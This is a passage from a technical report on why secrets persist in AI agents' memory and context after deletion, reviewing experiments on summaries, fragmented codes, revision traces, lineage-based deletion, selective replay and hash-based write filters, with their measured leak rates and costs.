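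The model could read most of the secrets directly, because the summary copied the stored messages word for word and the model received the whole memory with each question. Agents that kept no summaries recovered nothing. The result shows that an agent can delete a message and still leave its contents in the next context.

Summaries written by a model retain less secret information, but they too can still contain secrets after the original messages are deleted. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random codes in chat histories and had a model reduce each chat to its key personal facts. With Gemma 3 12B, an attacker could then extract 29% of the codes, down from 73%. In a smaller deletion test with 50 chat histories, the attacker could extract 21% of the codes from the summaries both before and after the system deleted the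 original messages. The share fell to zero when the system rewrote the summaries, deleted the codes from them or replaced the codes with a redaction notice.

### When only the parts survive

In another experiment, Saleh and colleagues tested whether an agent could rebuild a secret with no complete copy in memory. Each secret was a code made of a region, a word and a number. The memory held the three parts in separate, labelled records, and a public rule gave the order for joining them. The researchers checked all 1,248 versions of the memory that the models received in this part of the study, and none contained a complete code.

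This table shows the recovery gaps for three small open models from 2024, with the two test sets separated by a slash. Each set had 104 users:

| What the memory contained | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complete code | 0.538 / 0.587 | 1.000 / 0.721 | 0.962 / 0.971 |
| All three parts, kept separately | 0.817 / 0.615 | 0.990 / 0.856 | 0.923 / 0.923 |
| The region and word, but no number | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

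With all the parts available, the gaps ranged from 0.615 to 0.990. Qwen did better with the parts than with the complete code, which suggests that these rates depend partly on how the memory presents the information. When the number was missing, no model recovered a complete code, but every model still gave the region in at least 69 of 104 cases on each test set.

In the first experiment, by contrast, the agents recovered none of the secrets that the messages had given in parts. The agents' memory there didn't contain a complete set of labelled parts with a rule for joining them. Real secrets vary in how easy they are to reassemble. Anyone can put an area code in front of a phone number, but an attacker who finds two pieces of a token may not know that they belong together. The experiment that did supply labelled parts and a rule shows that small models can follow a simple joining rule, but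 not how often an agent would find the parts and the rule by itself. Larger current models might do better.

Saleh and colleagues also found that a recovery rate of zero can result from a scoring error. In one comparison, Mistral and Phi-3 scored zero, although 77 of Mistral's 104 replies on the first test set and 78 of Phi-3's contained the secret. This happened because the instructions told the models to put the answer in one field, but the scoring program read another.

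### Random keys and guessable facts

How much the surviving parts help depends on what is missing. Suppose the booking company gives each server a recovery code made from one of 8 regions, one of 64 words and one of 10,000 numbers, all chosen at random. The number of possible codes is

$$8\times 64\times 10{,}000=5{,}120{,}000.$$

| What survives | Codes still possible | Chance that one guess is right |
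|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,120,000 | 1 in 5,120,000 |
| Region | 640,000 | 1 in 640,000 |
| Region and word | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All three parts | 1 | Certain |

The missing number protects the code only if an attacker can't make many attempts. If the server locks after five wrong codes, the attacker has a 1 in 2,000 chance of guessing the right one. Without a limit, a program can try all 10,000 possibilities.

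Deleting part of a long random token makes it much safer if enough characters are removed. If someone finds half of a forty-character token of letters and digits, the other twenty characters have $62^{20}$ possible values, or about $7\times10^{35}$, which is too many for any attacker to try. If only the last four characters are missing, there are fewer than 15 million possibilities.

Facts about people are easier to guess because some answers are much more likely than others. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) asked two OpenAI models about fictional authors they had never encountered, and another model judged 32.5% and 35% of their answers correct. On a set of more specific personal facts, the two models scored only 1% and 1.7%. Deleting a guessable fact can only reduce a model's chance of answering correctly to that of a model that never had the fact, which is above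 zero.

### Erasing one message from a chat

Ohrimenko studied what happens when a user wants to delete one message from a long conversation. Information from a message can pass from reply to reply long after the original has left the model's context. In one of her examples, the model receives only the last five messages each time it replies. The user's first message says that they live in Paris, and message 4, a reply from the model, uses this information. When the model writes message 8, it receives messages 3 to 7, which include message 4 but not the first message, and message 8 reveals the location again.

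Commercial chatbots had related problems when Ohrimenko tried them. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories but mentioned it again because the chat history still contained it. Gemini let the user delete individual messages but kept replies that depended on them. In a ChatGPT example, a fact reappeared right after the user asked the model to forget it. These are single demonstrations and don't show how often deletion fails.

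Ohrimenko's remedy is DeLLM, a program that sits between the user and the model:

1. For each new message, DeLLM searches the stored conversation and gives the model at most five relevant earlier messages.
2. It records which messages the model received for each reply.
3. When the user deletes a message, it finds every reply that used the message, then every reply that used one of those, and so on.
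4. It removes them all.

The first step keeps the last one manageable. If every reply used the previous exchange, as in most chatbots, deleting one message would require deleting everything after it.

This table shows how often each system answered questions about the deleted facts correctly:

| System | Authors, GPT-4.1 nano | Authors, GPT-5 nano | Personal facts, GPT-4.1 nano | Personal facts, GPT-5 nano |
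|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the facts | 32.5% | 35% | 1% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary memory, asked to delete them | 70% | 95% | 96% | 98.5% |
| DeLLM | 27.5% | 37.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

DeLLM scores within five percentage points of a model that never had the facts. Deletion requests had little effect on the ordinary system. With GPT-5 nano, its score on questions about the authors even rose from 89% to 95%, possibly because the requests repeated the facts and put them closer to the questions.

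Giving the models fewer messages reduced accuracy on one set of conversations, where DeLLM scored 79% and 69% with the two models, compared with 84% and 76% when they received every message. On the longer author material, DeLLM did better than giving the models the full history. Deleting some facts didn't reduce its accuracy on the others.

Searching for and deleting messages with a similar meaning was much less precise than using DeLLM. In a test with 20 users, a search broad enough to match DeLLM's deletion rate removed so many unrelated messages that accuracy on the facts users wanted to keep fell from 100% to 25.8%.

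DeLLM tracks how the model's replies depend on earlier messages, but not how the user's messages relate to each other. If the user deletes "I live in Paris", a separate message about running beside the Seine may remain and hint at where they live. Ohrimenko leaves tool calls to future work, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work for the deployment agent.

### Documents that mention what was removed

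A model can also create a new copy of a secret while removing the old one. *Nothing to See Here* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who asked an assistant to take a password out of some code before sending it to someone else. The assistant replaced the password with a marker, then added a comment saying which password it had removed. Cleaning a log can similarly put a secret into an encrypted reasoning block, but anyone who receives the code file can read the comment.

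Zhang and colleagues call any statement about such an edit a revision trace. They found 26,753 requests for revisions in three public collections of conversations, and 2,363 of the revised replies (8.8%) contained a trace. Most of the requests didn't ask the assistant to withdraw anything. In the largest collection, 36.8% of the replies to requests that did ask for a withdrawal contained a trace.

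The researchers then built 100 tasks, such as writing a research brief or a message to a colleague, in which the user asks for an item and later withdraws it. They tested six models, both in ordinary chats and as agents with files. Traces appeared in 56.9% of the chat documents and 50.3% of the agent documents. Many traces show only that something changed, so it matters more whether a reader can identify the item. A reader who saw only the finished document did so for 13.7% of the chat documents and 13.4% of the agent documents.

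In documents that contained traces, the traces caused most of this leakage. Readers recovered the withdrawn item from 303 of these 1,239 documents. That number fell to 24 when the researchers deleted the sentence with the trace, but only to 293 when they instead deleted an unrelated sentence of similar length.

Mentioning an item and then withdrawing it was also worse than ruling it out from the start. Readers recovered the item from 14.7% of the documents after a withdrawal, compared with 4.3% in conversations of the same length where the user had never requested it. An employee who doesn't want a customer's name in a report should therefore leave it out of the first request, if possible.

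Readers recovered none of the credentials, whereas the recovery rate for personal information was 18.7%. The models often mentioned that they had removed a credential but rarely gave its value. However, only six of the benchmark's 200 items were credentials, and the password in the public conversation shows that a credential can be recovered.

Telling the model to return only the finished document reduced recovery from 15.3% to 4.7%. A filter that deleted sentences about the edit reduced it further, to 1.3% for chats and 3.1% for agents. The filter relied on a list of names for the withdrawn item, which a company would have to compile and protect like any other copy.

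### Deletion by lineage

Text searches miss reworded copies, so several designs follow the record of how the agent made each item. DeLLM does this for chat messages. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, extend it to an agent's long-term memory, including summaries, saved tool outputs and procedures the agent has learned. Their method has five steps:

1. **Record.** Whenever the agent stores an item, it also stores links to the items it used to make it.
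2. **Find.** After a deletion, the program follows these links forward from the deleted item to everything derived from it.
3. **Withdraw.** It makes all those items unavailable before it begins any repairs.
4. **Rebuild.** It makes new versions from sources that don't derive from the deleted item. If one item depends on another, it rebuilds them in order.
5. **Check.** It returns a new version to use only if that version passes tests, and leaves the rest withdrawn.

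In the deployment example, suppose the company deletes the contents of `deploy.env` from the agent's memory. The links lead from there to the deployment command, the command's output, `deploy.log` and the report to the employee. The program withdraws all four. It can rebuild the report from the employee's original request and a fresh check of which version the test server is running, since neither contains the token. It can't rebuild the command's old output, because the command contained the token.

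An item may have several sources. *Stashbird* (2026), a memory system for conversational agents, records which conversations support each stored fact. When a user deletes a conversation, it keeps the facts that other conversations also support and removes the rest. It also withholds any affected summary until it has written a new one. This is sensible if the user wants to delete a conversation, but to delete a fact, the program has to find every conversation that contains it.

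In AfterDeleteBench, deletion by lineage reduced recovery to zero in every setting where the researchers tested it, including memories that held a code in three parts. The test's design partly guarantees this result, because the benchmark kept a complete record of what each summary came from. Saleh and colleagues call this an idealised upper bound.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar result. When the links were complete, none of the affected items stayed available after a deletion, which follows from step 3. In six existing memory systems without such a mechanism, between 70% and 90% of the affected items stayed available. These figures count items the agent could still use and don't measure how often anyone could recover a secret from them.

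### What deletion by lineage costs

The main drawback is losing useful material. After deletions in ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks, Zhao and colleagues' program restored 22.4% of the derived items that were candidates for repair. In MemoryArena, which tests memory over many sessions, it restored only 5.1%, because most items needed the deleted source as an input. When the researchers corrected a source instead of deleting it, the program had a replacement to work from and restored 45.1% in ToolBench and 33.1% in MemoryArena.

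Repairs also take computing time, so the program chooses which items to rebuild. If item $i$ has value $w_i$ and repair cost $c_i$, it sets $x_i=1$ for the items it selects and $x_i=0$ for the others, in order to maximise

$$\sum_i (w_i-\lambda c_i)x_i.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight given to resource use. The program may select an item only if it also selects everything that item needs. After deletions, this method restored over 90% as many items as trying every possible repair, while using about 60% of the resources.

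Withdrawing everything first roughly doubles the repair time, but without this step the agent can keep using the affected items until the repair is finished. When the program checked only the format of rebuilt items, 88.6% of the faulty ones passed. The full set of checks caught all the faulty items in the experiment, although Zhao and colleagues warn that an item can pass and still be wrong in some later situation.

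If an agent trains a model on its past sessions, deleting the stored items doesn't change the model's weights. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the trained model suppressed only 12.5% of the deleted material, even though the stored items were no longer available. Retraining the model as well raised this to 86.4%.

### Missing links

Deletion by lineage fails when the record is incomplete, and a few gaps can do a lot of damage. Zhao and colleagues removed links at random and measured how many affected items stayed available:

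| Links missing | Affected items still available |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

One missing link can hide everything beyond it. If the program can reach an item only through a chain of $L$ links and each is missing with probability $p$, it misses the item with probability

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $L=19$, the formula gives 9%, 17%, 32% and 62%, close to the measured values. The real chains probably varied in length, but the formula shows why 99% completeness isn't nearly enough for a memory that keeps building on its own summaries.

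Links can be missing for ordinary reasons, such as an employee pasting the agent's report into a ticket or a program writing to a log that the memory system doesn't track. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, notes that systems which condense old material into summaries have often already destroyed the links a deletion would need to follow. The company can't restore these links afterwards, so it has to start recording them before there is anything to delete.

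A cautious program might record too many links instead. In a simple agent, every call receives the whole transcript, so everything after the token first appears could derive from it. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Forgetting Without Restarting* that without a way to trace the influence of individual tokens, only items from before the exposure are certain to be clean. Within a single session of the deployment agent, deletion by lineage therefore means returning to the point before the agent opened the file. It preserves more items in long-term memory, or in a system like DeLLM that gives each call only a few earlier items.

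### Restarting from before the exposure

Restarting doesn't require a complete record of links, as long as the company knows when the secret first entered. If a session has $T$ steps and the secret enters at step $\tau$, the agent has to repeat

$$T-\tau+1$$

steps. In the 40-call example, the token first enters the context in call 6, so the agent would have to repeat 35 calls. If it had entered in call 38, only three would be necessary.

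Yao and colleagues automated this in a method called selective replay. It restores the agent's saved state from just before the exposure, removes the secret from the input and then runs the later steps again. Tools that change something in the outside world run only in simulation, so that the agent doesn't deploy the same program twice. The researchers compared this with other methods on three sets of tasks, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B:

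| Method | Runs that revealed the information, by task set | Tokens processed again |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86%, 100%, 97% | 36 |
| Delete the long-term memory record | 86%, 100%, 97% | 36 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 38%, 72%, 0% | 55 |
| Remove the original message | 84%, 94%, 39% | 200 |
| Remove the message and everything derived from it | 0%, 0%, 0% | 36 |
| Selective replay | 0%, 0%, 0% | 133 |
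| Start again from the beginning | 0%, 0%, 0% | 1,235 |

Deleting the memory record changed nothing, because the current session still contained the information. Telling the agent to forget seemed to help, but when the researchers asked in six different ways, the agent revealed the information in every test run. Removing everything derived from the original message stopped the leaks, but it also removed summaries and plans that the agent would have had even if it had never seen the message.

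Selective replay processed about one-ninth as many tokens as a full restart. A full restart with ordinary caching needed only 202 tokens, so most of that saving is available without the new method. The rest depended on knowing which later steps were unrelated to the secret. In these tests, half of them were, and the researchers specified which ones.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether deleted information still affected the agent's choices. A user had ruled out one of two similar providers and later withdrawn that preference. An agent that had never known about the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time. After the researchers removed the original message, the agent avoided the provider 80% of the time, although it never mentioned the reason. With selective replay, the rate returned to 32%. A search for the deleted text would not have detected a problem in any of these cases.

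A restart can't undo an email the agent has already sent. It also depends on the user's later messages being the same, which may not be true if the user was replying to something the agent said about the secret. The secret's source must be removed too, or the restarted agent will probably read the secret again.

For a short session, restarting is still the simplest choice. It also passes Anthropic's prefix check, because cutting off the end of a transcript changes nothing before the remaining reasoning blocks.

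### Blocking exact matches in new memories

A write filter checks each new entry before the agent stores it in long-term memory. The filter in AfterDeleteBench keeps a keyed hash of the deleted secret and its label, so it doesn't need to keep the secret itself. It rejects any new entry that produces exactly the same hash.

The filter blocked every attempt to store the recovered secret but didn't affect the first recovery. With up to ten questions, the tester recovered 73.5% of the secrets on the first test set whether the filter was on or off. In a new session with the filter on, the agent still gave the secret in 68% of cases because the old summary remained. Deletion by lineage reduced both figures to zero.

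A filter is more useful after the company has cleaned the memory, because it can then stop an old copy from returning. How much this helps seems to depend on the model. Among 76 cases where the tester had recovered the secret, letting Qwen save it raised the number later recalled from 64 to 76. For Mistral and Phi-3, saving the secret had no consistent effect.

The filter only catches exact matches, so it also misses a secret that has been paraphrased or whose case or spacing has changed. In the researchers' tests, it correctly allowed 20 harmless entries that closely resembled a secret, some differing by a single character, but it would also allow the real secret with one letter changed.

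The hash key also needs protection, at least when the secret is short. Anyone with both the key and the stored hash could use an ordinary computer to hash all 5,120,000 of the company's recovery codes in seconds and see which one matched. The same search would be infeasible for a random forty-character token.
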